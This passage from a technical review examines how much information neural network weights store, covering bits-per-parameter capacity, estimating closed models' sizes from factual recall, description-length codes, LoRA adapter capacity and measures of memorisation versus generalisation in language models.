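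The logarithm follows from the way the table grows. With n entities and three relations, there are 3n facts of log₂ n bits each. The table has about nd parameters, far more than the rest of a large network of this kind, so the capacity is roughly

3n log₂ n / nd = 3 log₂ n / d bits per parameter.

If capacity per parameter is constant, d must grow in proportion to log₂ n. For the largest dataset, 2.2 bits per parameter gives d = 3 × 14.02 / 2.2 ≈ 19, which matches the width that Basareh and colleagues found. Width can't grow more slowly than log₂ n in the long run, because with b-bit weights the file-size bound requires d to be at least about 3 log₂ n / b. In a design where each new entity adds its own row of parameters, logarithmic growth in width and storage proportional to the number of parameters are therefore the same result.

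Storage per parameter was 0.72 to 1.80 bits for the five smallest datasets and settled between 2.04 and 2.19 bits for larger ones. In statistical tests, Basareh and colleagues rejected curves that keep rising and found the data compatible with curves that level off.

They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed the mix of entities and relations. Fewer entities mean a smaller embedding table, and the network had to become much wider. The last two columns below follow from the widths they report:

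| Entities | Relations | Narrowest width | Share of parameters in embeddings | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 99% | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 94% | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 56% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 26% | 1.8 |

The network stored about 2 bits per parameter whether nearly all of its parameters were embeddings or only a quarter were. Adding layers also left the figure at roughly 2 bits. At a width of 8, a one-layer network could memorise 730 facts and a sixteen-layer network 4,850. That is less than seven times as many facts for sixteen times the depth, but the deeper network had only about nine times as many parameters, including embeddings.

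Reaching these figures took careful tuning. When Basareh and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of log N. Tuning also determined whether networks could use redundancy in the facts. If A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A, and a network that uses this symmetry has less to store. With full tuning, datasets of symmetric facts needed narrower networks than datasets of random facts, but with limited tuning both needed the same width.

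Lu and colleagues had found that networks store redundant facts wastefully. A network that learned who runs each company and also which company each person runs did no better than one that learned the two directions for unrelated companies. Better tuning might have reduced this waste, but the tasks differed too much to be sure.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If capacity is proportional to size, one can estimate how large a network must be to memorise a given collection of facts. Lu and colleagues did this for Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that memorising all of it in 100 passes would take a trillion parameters, not counting embeddings. That is more than 3,000 times the number of non-embedding parameters in the largest network they trained. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes, far more than the 100 assumed in this estimate.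 If each fact carried 20 bits, for example, the whole database would contain 300 billion bits, which would fit in 150 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reversed the calculation, using models' factual recall to estimate their size when developers don't disclose it. Li wrote 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. The answers are facts that one can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line in the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation.

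Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the parameter count on the line that matches its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. Five more percentage points would double the estimate. Li gives a 90% prediction interval of a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. The models of known size used for the line include only two well-separated points at or above a trillion parameters, so estimates in that range are even less certain.

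Li motivates the method with a capacity bound. A network that stores F bits, and can store at most c bits per parameter, must have at least F/c parameters. But the questions alone give a very low minimum. Even at 20 bits each, all 1,311 remaining answers would total about 26,000 bits, which fit in 13,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The bound also needs a true maximum for c, but figures such as 2 and 3.6 are the most that particular training runs achieved. Song and Ye make the same point about their own measurements.

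The estimates in the trillions therefore come from the regression, which assumes that closed models resemble the open ones in their training data and in how readily they answer. The method would underestimate the size of a large model trained on little text. It would also underestimate a model that declines to answer when unsure, because Li counts refusals as failures. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

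The estimate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the data. The first version of Li's paper subtracted points for wrong answers but did not let the score for any level of obscurity fall below zero, and it estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, removed that floor and the ambiguous questions they could identify, and got about 1.5 trillion. They did not consider their own figure reliable either. In reply, Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised version of the paper drops the penalty and reports ranges.

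All their checks also supported Li's finding that open models released in 2026 recalled no more of these facts than 2023 models with the same number of parameters. Scores on reasoning tests, however, had risen sharply over the same period.

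## What counts as a stored state when weights are trained

To apply Hartley's rule to trained weights, one has to decide which differences between them count. A program that saves a file to disk can write any pattern of bits, and another program can read every bit back. Training instead adjusts weights step by step from random starting values. It may be unable to reach some bit patterns, and others may differ only because training started from different random numbers.

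### A network with two weights

A simple network takes a number x, adds a weight a, then adds a weight b to give its output. Both weights are whole numbers from −8 to 7, so each takes up 4 bits. In every training example, the correct output is x + 2m, where m is a fixed whole number from −4 to 3. All eight values of m are equally likely, so the dataset carries 3 bits.

Training starts from a = r and b = −r, where r is a random whole number that also lies between −4 and 3. The first outputs are therefore wrong by 2m. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Since a and b affect the output equally, both change by the same amount, and with a suitable step size a single step gives

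a = m + r and b = m − r.

If m = 3 and r = 2, training ends at a = 5 and b = 1. If m = 3 and r = −1, it ends at a = 2 and b = 4. Both networks output x + 6. The data determine the sum of the weights, and the random start determines their difference. The number of states depends on the definition:

| What counts as a state | Number of states | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bit pattern of the weight file | 256 | 8 |
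| A function from inputs to outputs | 31 | 4.95 |
| A function, ignoring output errors of up to 1 | 11 | 3.46 |
| An end point of training from any of the eight starts | 64 | 6 |
| An end point of training from one known start | 8 | 3 |

Someone who can only try inputs finds out a + b, which runs from −16 to 14, so they can distinguish 31 functions. If errors of up to 1 don't matter, 11 functions can replace all 31 because, for example, adding 6 is close enough to adding 5 or 7. Training ends at a different point for every pair of m and r, but many end points give the same function, so there are more end points than functions.

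The 64 end points are equally likely, so H(W) is 6 bits. Eight end points are still possible once the dataset is known, so H(W|D) is 3 bits. The mutual information, I(D;W), is the difference of 3 bits, which is all the information in the dataset.

Counting bit patterns or end points gives an upper limit on I(D;W). The number of functions limits only what someone can learn from the outputs, because the exact weights may reveal more. A count that allows some error can fall below I(D;W). For example, if errors of up to 2 are acceptable, seven functions are enough, which gives 2.8 bits. The number of end points depends on the allowed datasets as well as the network.

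### What the random start adds

Half of the entropy in these weights comes from r, which has nothing to do with the data. Someone who has both weights can calculate m as (a + b)/2 without knowing r, but someone who has only a needs r as well. If a = 5, for example, m could be 2 or 3. On average, a alone gives 0.70 bits about m, but a and r together give all 3, since m = a − r.

The same reasoning applies to any network. Let R be everything random in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, chosen independently of the data. Then I(D;R) = 0, and by the chain rule

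I(D;W) ≤ I(D;W|R) ≤ bP.

Knowing R can only make the weights more informative, but the file-size bound still holds.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) explains why a random start need not add to the net number of bits sent. Suppose a sender uses 6 bits to transmit a and b to a receiver who knows the training method but not r. Instead of tossing coins, the sender could choose r using three bits of some other message. Once the receiver has the data, they can repeat the training, work out r and read off those three bits. The net total is 3 bits, the same as for a receiver who already knew r. Hinton and van Camp call this the "bits back" argument.

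A program usually generates all the starting weights from one short number, the seed. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2^64 sets of starting weights, so their entropy is at most 64 bits even in a network with billions of weights. But recovering the seed from the weights would usually be impractical. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum entropy for any observer limited to polynomial-time computation, the usual formal standard for what is practical. A decoder that has the seed can therefore regenerate the starting weights with no further data, but they are almost incompressible for a decoder that doesn't. Methods that examine only the weight file, such as the entropy estimate in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026), cannot separate the random start from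 what training added.

If the seed R is fixed and training is otherwise deterministic, the data determine the weights completely, so H(W|D,R) = 0 and I(D;W|R) = H(W|R). All the remaining variation in the weights then counts as information about the data, including final digits that have no effect on the predictions. These digits resemble a checksum, a short number computed from a whole file, which rules out nearly every other file but isn't enough to rebuild a long one. The information in the weights may therefore be far more than the network can use. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that with real-valued weights, the mutual information can even be infinite.

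One can instead ask whether a change in the data moves the final weights far enough to change the loss noticeably. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, trained an image network twice from the same seed, on datasets that differed in one example. The two sets of final weights were close together compared with how far the weights could move before the loss changed noticeably. Achille and colleagues took this as a sign that training had not memorised that example.

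### Measuring information by the noise a weight tolerates

Hinton and van Camp turned this kind of tolerance into a number of bits. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a bell curve P for the likely values of a weight. After training, the sender describes the weight by a second bell curve Q, whose width is the amount of random noise that the weight can take without spoiling the predictions too much. By the bits-back argument, sending the noisy weight costs

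KL(Q‖P) = the average of log₂(Q/P) over values drawn from Q.

Suppose P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is centred on 0.5. The weight takes 0.6 bits if it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 2.8 bits at 0.1 and 6.1 bits at 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits.

The number of bits needed to describe a weight depends on how many of its digits matter, which can't be determined from its size. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes this point against weight decay and other methods that penalise large weights. A small weight can in principle store a whole text corpus in its later digits. Almost any noise would corrupt those digits, so Hinton and van Camp's measure would assign the weight a very large number of bits.

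Achille and colleagues made the trade-off explicit. They choose P before seeing the data, then choose Q to minimise

training loss under Q + β × KL(Q‖P),

where β sets how much extra loss one will accept to save a bit. The information in the weights is then a curve that depends on β rather than a single number. It also depends on P. Averaged over datasets, the cheapest P is the average of Q over all of them, and the expected cost then equals I(D;W). In the two-weight network, Q covers the eight end points for one value of m and P covers all 64, so the cost is log₂(64/8) = 3 bits.

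Nobody can average over every dataset a real network might have seen. But if P and Q are both bell curves, one can estimate the information in the weights from a single trained network, using the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predictions change with the weights. Achille and colleagues compared this estimate with the mutual information in a one-parameter example where they could calculate both. The estimate was too high by orders of magnitude.

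Still, noise-based information behaves like storage in some experiments. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) limited the information in an image classifier's weights and tested how much the classifier needed to fit its training labels. The amount grew in proportion to the number of images when the labels were random, but with real labels it levelled off at a value that depended on the dataset and not much on the number of images.

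The absolute figures are harder to defend. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, carry at most 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the codelength of a typical network's millions of weights is far greater, so most of it cannot be information about the labels.

The result also depends on which weights are used to express a given function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units to make networks arbitrarily sensitive to small weight changes without altering their functions. If the weights into a unit grow 1,000-fold and those out of it shrink to match, the outgoing weights tolerate only a thousandth as much noise, so the number of bits changes even though P stays the same. The paper is about generalisation, meaning performance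 on new examples, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise reports that both sensitive and insensitive networks can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. For storage, one could take the lowest number of bits among all weight settings that give the same function, but finding it in a large network would be difficult.

### Information that no single weight holds

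Hinton and van Camp's method also treats the noise in different weights as independent. In the two-weight network, only the sum of a and b matters, so adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b changes nothing. But independent errors in a and b both disturb the output, so the method treats both numbers as having to be precise and overstates the information stored. Measuring the information in each weight separately understates it. Each weight gives 0.70 bits about m, or 1.40 in total, while the pair together gives 3.

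Two weights can together store information that neither stores alone. Suppose training leaves weight a at its random initial value r and sets weight b to m − r, where m is the number to be stored and the numbers wrap around after eight values, like the hours on a clock. Whatever m is, a and b are each equally likely to have any of the eight values, but their sum gives m exactly. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, works on the same principle. The 3 bits belong to the pair, so 1.5 bits per parameter would be only an average.

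Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, looked for this effect in networks trained by Hebb's rule. They derived an approximate formula for the information that a group of n weights holds about one stored pattern and evaluated it for groups of up to 20 weights. The information grew slightly faster than the number of weights, roughly as a power of n with fitted exponents of 1.07 and 1.05. Both confidence intervals include 1, so this alone is weak evidence. In a separate test, information per weight did rise with group size.

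Fan and Mysore extended the trend to whole networks and concluded that the number of stored patterns grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.2. That would exceed Abu-Mostafa and St. Jacques' limit of one arbitrary vector per neuron. They explain the difference by noting that the weights can contain information that the network's dynamics cannot retrieve. But the trend can't continue indefinitely with a fixed number of bits per weight, because the information per weight would eventually exceed the file-size bound.

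A measure that treats all the weights together avoids the assumption of independent noise. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compare the volume of all allowed weight settings with the volume of those whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, the codelength is approximately

log₂(total volume / acceptable volume) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε).

The number λ is called the learning coefficient. If all d weights affect the loss separately, λ is d/2. If a and b could be any real numbers, the acceptable settings would form a strip along the line a + b = 2m, with a width proportional to √ε. Then λ would be 1/2 instead of 1, and making ε a hundred times smaller would add 3.3 bits instead of 6.6.

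Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more precise weights, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training. Both quantities rose during training. These results support the link between λ and necessary precision, but the true λ of these models is unknown, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings used. The method also cannot separate precision that serves particular training examples from precision that serves the language as a whole.

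### Encoding the training run instead of the weights

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier found that codes based on noisy weights compressed training labels, but only with networks that predicted worse. A prequential code, which never transmits the weights, did much better. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a first block of labels using the network's predictions, both train on that block, and the sender encodes the next block using the improved network. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained weights exactly.

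The early labels take more bits to encode because the network has not learned much yet. The regret is the total number of bits used minus the number the labels would need under the final network. In the two-weight network with a known start, the first example takes 3 bits to encode and would take none after training, so the regret is 3 bits, the same as I(D;W|R). With random labels, if the network predicts unseen ones at chance throughout, the regret equals the number of bits it has memorised by the end.

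Yang and colleagues proved that the average regret is at least the information that the weights hold about the labels, given the inputs. Their proof requires the network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal reader would after seeing the exact weights. They note that this condition can fail when a network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels. Capacity experiments aim for that kind of memorisation, so the theorem may not cover them.

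They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the regret with the gap between the loss on new images and on training images. The correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for a noise-based estimate of the mutual information. Regret is evidently the better indicator of overfitting, but the experiment doesn't test whether it gives the right number of bits.

Finzi and colleagues also prefer to encode the training process, because storing the weights directly can take far more bits than the information they contain, especially in a large model trained on little data. They want to estimate epiplexity, which is the length of the model in the shortest description of the data that a decoder can use within a fixed computing time. Epiplexity is almost zero for uniformly random data, because memorising random strings takes as many bits as it saves and the shortest model is a program for the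 uniform distribution. Morris and colleagues' largest network nevertheless held 25 million bits of such data. The results are compatible because epiplexity measures only the structure there is to learn, whereas capacity includes any arbitrary data the weights can hold.

### Adapters on a frozen network

Tan and colleagues' study of LoRA adapters is the best available test of how much training and the rest of the network affect storage. An adapter is a small set of new weights that training adjusts while the original network stays frozen. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. If the frozen matrix has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, the adapter has r(d₁ + d₂) parameters, where r is its rank. Anyone who already has the frozen network needs only the adapter to reconstruct the trained one, so only the adapter's parameters count as memory.

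Tan and colleagues used the same kind of random sequences as Morris and colleagues, with 704 bits each. Their main frozen network had 2.2 million parameters and had learned from Wikipedia text. It initially needed 1,165 bits for a random sequence, because it expected ordinary language. An adapter therefore had to remove a handicap of 461 bits before any saving counted. The results, in bits per trained parameter, were:

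| What they trained | Trained parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
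| LoRA, attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The number of stored bits rose during training while the weight files stayed the same size, so a short run would have understated capacity. Doubling the training from 128,000 to 256,000 steps still added 2 to 4% in most cases and 6 to 7% for the rank-1 and attention adapters, so all these figures are lower bounds. The result for the whole network is close to the 3.83 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit weights. As expected, the networks saved almost nothing on 1,024 unseen random sequences, less than 0.25 bits each.

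Feed-forward adapters stored 51% more per parameter than attention adapters with almost the same number of parameters. A feed-forward adapter directly changes the network's internal numbers at each position, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, where the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53. Some of that gap may come from poor training, because the attention adapter stored nothing when the learning rate was higher.

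Raising the adapter's rank from 1 to 16 also increased the bits stored per parameter, as the number of parameters grew 16-fold and the stored bits nearly 23-fold. Adding weights made the others more useful, as in Fan and Mysore's networks, although larger adapters may simply be easier to train.

The clearest evidence that capacity depends on more than the trained weights came from training the same kind of adapter on different frozen networks. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps on a network with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia network. The random network's output layer produced such small scores that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, storage on the random network rose to 3.23 bits per parameter,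 more than the 2.96 that the Wikipedia network reached with the same addition. The adapter therefore didn't need features learned from text to store this much.

The rise amounts to about 495,000 bits, of which the new number could hold at most 32. The new number let the adapter's existing weights affect the predictions more strongly. Even with the 2% limit, the predictions could in principle have saved about 5.4 bits per token, or 710,000 bits over the dataset. The adapter stored only 140,000, so it was evidently hard to get near that maximum through training.

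Prompt tuning trains vectors that the network receives before its input, as if they were extra words. Tan and colleagues trained 190 of them, which stored about 6,900 bits, or ten sequences' worth. They cite a theorem by Wang and Lin showing that a suitable transformer of fixed size can memorise n sequences of length N with a prompt of about √(nN) vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the 64 sequences of 64 tokens in this test, that is about 64 vectors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this network could do the same, or that training would find the right vectors. The figure of 0.19 also comes from a single run.

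On the larger Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters reached 2.2 and 2.0 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and were still improving. Continuing the smaller model's run to 64,000 steps raised its figure to 2.5. When the dataset was far too large, the measured total could be zero even though the adapter had learned something. An adapter trained on 6,400 sequences reduced the codelength of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but no training sequence got below 704 bits, so nothing counted as memorised.

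### What different kinds of training put into an adapter

Tan and colleagues then compared two ways of training the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on ordinary tasks. Supervised fine-tuning provides the correct answer and raises the probability that the model generates it. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model generate several answers and rewards the correct ones, so a correct answer enters training only if the model generates it.

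Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached about 94 to 96% accuracy on three-digit addition. To separate memorisation from skill, Tan and colleagues measured how much better each adapter compressed its 2,000 training answers than 2,000 unseen ones. They subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO about 57. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have held more than 4 million bits.

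In a second task, the model had to copy details from short personnel records. Tan and colleagues added questions whose answers appeared only as training targets, such as a random code for a fictitious user. With supervised fine-tuning, the model stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit codes. The model saw the training set three times. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once in the set, and 23.8 bits when the code appeared 16 times.

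GRPO stored none of these bits because the model never generated a correct eight-digit code to reward. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the model generated 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were right. The average codelength of these codes fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess. In the addition task, the model already answered most questions correctly, so GRPO could reward right answers often enough to store a little about them.

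## Separating stored text from learned language

Unlike random strings, ordinary text lets a network save bits by learning the language as well as by storing passages. If a network gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", it may have stored that exact sentence from its training data, or it may have learned the fact from thousands of others. To count the stored bits, one has to divide the saving between these two sources.

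### Information about the sample and about its source

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, make this division with conditional mutual information. The training data X are a random sample from a source P, which is a probability distribution over examples. Training turns X into a model M. The learner doesn't know P in advance, so P counts as random too. The information in the model that is specific to the sample is

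I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P).

This is how much M reduces the uncertainty about X for an observer who already knows P completely. For text, such an observer would know everything about the language but not which passages were in the training data.

P affects M only through X, so the chain rule gives

I(X;M) = I(P;M) + I(X;M|P).

Morris and colleagues call the first term on the right generalisation and the second unintended memorisation. Suppose every training example is eight bits long. The source gives every example the same first three bits, with all eight possible openings equally likely, and coin tosses determine the other five bits of each example. A model that stores two examples in full holds 13 bits, 3 about the source and 10 about the sample. A model that stores only the shared opening holds just the 3 bits about the source.

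### Why accurate learners keep irrelevant details

That division is easy because the learner knows which bits come from the source. Brown and colleagues study tasks where it can't tell. In one, each example is a string of d bits that belongs to one of several clusters. Each cluster fixes the values at some randomly chosen positions and leaves the rest to coin tosses. The learner sees strings labelled by cluster and has to name the cluster of a new string.

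Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, each cluster fixes 100 of them, and the learner has seen one string from each of two clusters. A new string agrees with the stored string from its own cluster in about 550 positions, and with the other in about 500. If the learner compares all 1,000 positions, the string from the right cluster matches better about 99% of the time. If it kept only 100 randomly chosen positions, this falls to about 76%. About 900 bits of each stored string are irrelevant, but the learner can't tell which ones from a single example.

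Brown and colleagues proved that in such tasks, any learner whose error rate is within a small constant of the best possible must have I(X;M|P) at least proportional to nd, where n is the number of examples. The result holds for every training algorithm and model type. In a simplified version of next-word prediction, the model must hold almost all the information about a sizeable share of its examples. The file-size bound then requires the weight file to be at least that large.

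These tasks have a long tail of clusters that contribute exactly one example each. With more examples per cluster, the learner can identify the irrelevant positions because they vary, and a far smaller model is then enough for some of the tasks. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, a 2025 paper that uses the same measure, also finds that memorisation is necessary when the learner has a single relevant sample of high-dimensional binary data.

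The proofs also assume that the clusters are independent, which Brown and colleagues describe as a significant simplification for language. Learning about one topic usually helps with others, so the theorem doesn't give the number of bits that a language model has to store. It does show that storing irrelevant details isn't always a defect of training. Brown and colleagues also recovered training examples from simple classifiers trained on synthetic clusters. They searched for inputs that the classifier assigned to a chosen cluster with high probability, and this worked very well for clusters with only one training example.

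### The bits memorised from one sentence

I(X;M|P) depends on the unknown source of the text and is an average over possible datasets. Morris and colleagues wanted a figure for one particular string. Their ideal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, so in practice they use the probabilities of two models. A reference model stands in for the source, and the unintended memorisation of a string x is

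−log₂ p_reference(x) − [−log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x))].

This is the rule for random sequences, with a reference model in place of the uniform code. It gives log₂(p_trained/p_reference) bits if the trained model assigns the text a higher probability than the reference model does, and zero otherwise.

Take the sentence "The museum on Alder Street opened in 1937", and suppose it has nine tokens and a probability of 2^(−14) under the trained model. If a small reference model gives it a probability of 2^(−48), the unintended memorisation is 48 − 14 = 34 bits. All the probabilities here are invented, except in the uniform code, which uses the vocabulary of 100,277 tokens:

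| Reference | Codelength under the reference | Unintended memorisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform code over all tokens | 149.5 bits | 135.5 bits |
| Small language model | 48 bits | 34 bits |
| Large language model | 35 bits | 21 bits |
| Large model trained on another article about the museum | 12 bits | 0 bits |

Each row compares the same trained model with a different reference. The model's grammar and spelling count as memorisation when the reference is the uniform code, but even the museum's opening date doesn't count under the last reference, because someone could have learned it elsewhere.

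Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, draw an analogy with an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. Their recitals are identical, but the German speaker's depends less on memory because they could have guessed many of the words.

### Which reference to use

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a general language model is a poor reference for a model with specialised training. A model that has learned to write medical reports will predict even unseen reports better than a general model does, and the formula counts the difference as memorisation. Applying the same formula to unseen text can reveal this error. If the museum sentence scores 34 bits and comparable unseen sentences score 30, most of the 34 bits come from the weak reference.

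The most direct method compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. Whatever a model can learn about the example from the rest of the data then cancels out. Estimating this for many examples can take hundreds of training runs, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use two. They split the data randomly into halves, train one model on each half in the same way, and use each model as the reference for the other's examples. Averaged over random splits, this gives the same answer as the full comparison would for models trained on half the data, but a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate.

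One experiment distinguishes deriving an answer from storing it. The researchers trained models on invented job applications and asked for each applicant's "portal number", which a hidden rule computed from six details in the file. The files were the same in every version, but the rule ranged from a small lookup table to a sum of six terms that wrapped around like the hours on a clock. To test for storage, they removed the file from the prompt, leaving only the applicant's name and identification number.

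With the easy rule, the models learned to compute the number and had memorised almost nothing when their loss on unseen files was lowest. With rules too hard to learn, they memorised more, because linking each name to its number was the only way to reduce the training loss. The amount stored therefore depended on what else the network could learn, even though the input text was identical.

A reference model can also get worse during training. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language and compared three rules for when memorisation of a string begins. Under the fixed rule, it begins when the loss on the string falls below 0.2. Under the counterfactual rule, it begins when the loss falls below that of a reference model at the same stage of training that never saw the string. Their own contextual rule is stricter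 because the loss must fall below the lowest loss that the reference model reaches at any stage.

Under the fixed rule, the most frequent of three strings counted as memorised after 6 passes through the data, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The other two rules reversed this order. Frequent strings in this language share more of their structure with other strings, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen them, and training on them takes longer to improve on those predictions.

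The counterfactual and contextual rules can also give different amounts. Suppose the model trained without the string reaches a codelength of 30 bits for it, which then rises to 45 as the model overfits its other data. If the model trained with the string needs 20 bits at that point, the counterfactual rule gives 25 memorised bits (45 − 20) and the contextual rule gives 10 (30 − 20). The 15-bit difference arises because overfitting made the model without the string worse at predicting it, so the contextual figure seems closer to what the weights have stored about the string.

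### Memorisation of web text

Morris and colleagues repeated their capacity experiments with text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, in place of random tokens. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens, then removed duplicates again because cutting had made 1 to 2% of the sequences identical. They then trained networks of different sizes on datasets of different sizes.

The experiments used two reference models. One had the same number of parameters as the network under test but was trained on the whole dataset. The other, called an oracle, was whichever model compressed the test text best, and it could be much larger than the network under test. Measured against the same-size reference, memorisation per sequence rose with network size and fell with dataset size.

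The description suggests that the same-size reference's training data included the sequences under test. If so, this is a weakness, because anything the reference had stored about them would cancel out. The effect should be small when the dataset is large. A network that can hold 25 million bits, trained on 4 million sequences, can store only about 6 bits of each on average.

Memorisation measured against the oracle first rose with dataset size and then fell. A small network trained on a few sequences predicts them better than the oracle does, so total memorisation grows at first as sequences are added. On a large dataset, the small network stores less of each sequence and has to rely more on general patterns, which the oracle uses better.

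Part of this fall comes from using the oracle as the reference. Suppose a small network encodes a typical unseen sequence in 300 bits and one it was trained on in 290, while the oracle encodes either in 240. Training has saved 10 bits, but the formula gives zero because the network still uses more bits than the oracle. The falling curve shows how much the small network adds to what the oracle already provides, which may be much less than the network has stored.

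### Test loss near the capacity limit

A network uses the same weights to store examples and to learn the language. Morris and colleagues found that the loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They measured the dataset's size in bits, using the reference model's codelengths, and the network's capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

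The pattern is a form of double descent, which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues had found in many kinds of networks (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019). As they made a network larger, its results on new data improved, got worse, and then improved again. Some networks also did worse with more training data. Nakkiran and colleagues related the peak in error to the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit, a capacity counted in examples instead of bits.

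Morris and colleagues put the turning point at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on network size. That is plausible for networks as small as theirs. If each token carries 5 bits, 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens carry 32 million bits, which would fill a network of about 9 million parameters.

They suggest that a network with no room left for separate examples has to share information between them, which leads it to general patterns. They offer this only as one theory. The position of the peak fits it, but other changes could produce a peak in the same place. The 2025 abstract described the change as grokking. The abstract of the 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops that word and says only that unintended memorisation decreases as models begin to generalise. The new wording is better because grokking happens within a single training run, while these results compare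 separate runs on datasets of different sizes.

### Extraction from seen and unseen text

To test extraction, Morris and colleagues gave a network the opening of a sequence and had it generate the most probable next token at each step. With the first 32 tokens as a prompt, networks trained on very small datasets reproduced the rest of every training sequence. The extraction rate fell as the dataset grew but levelled off above zero.

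A network can complete a common phrase or a numbered list without having stored that particular text, so successful extraction alone doesn't prove storage. Morris and colleagues ran the same extraction test on 10,000 sequences that the networks had never seen. For large datasets, the extraction rate was almost identical for training text and unseen text. They concluded that all successful extraction from sufficiently large deduplicated datasets came from generalisation.

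That conclusion does not follow for every sequence, because the comparison shows only that storage contributed little to the average rate. If the rate on unseen text were 1%, for example, a sample of 10,000 would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is 2,000 sequences in a training set of a million. That many could be extractable only because the network had stored them, without making a detectable difference.

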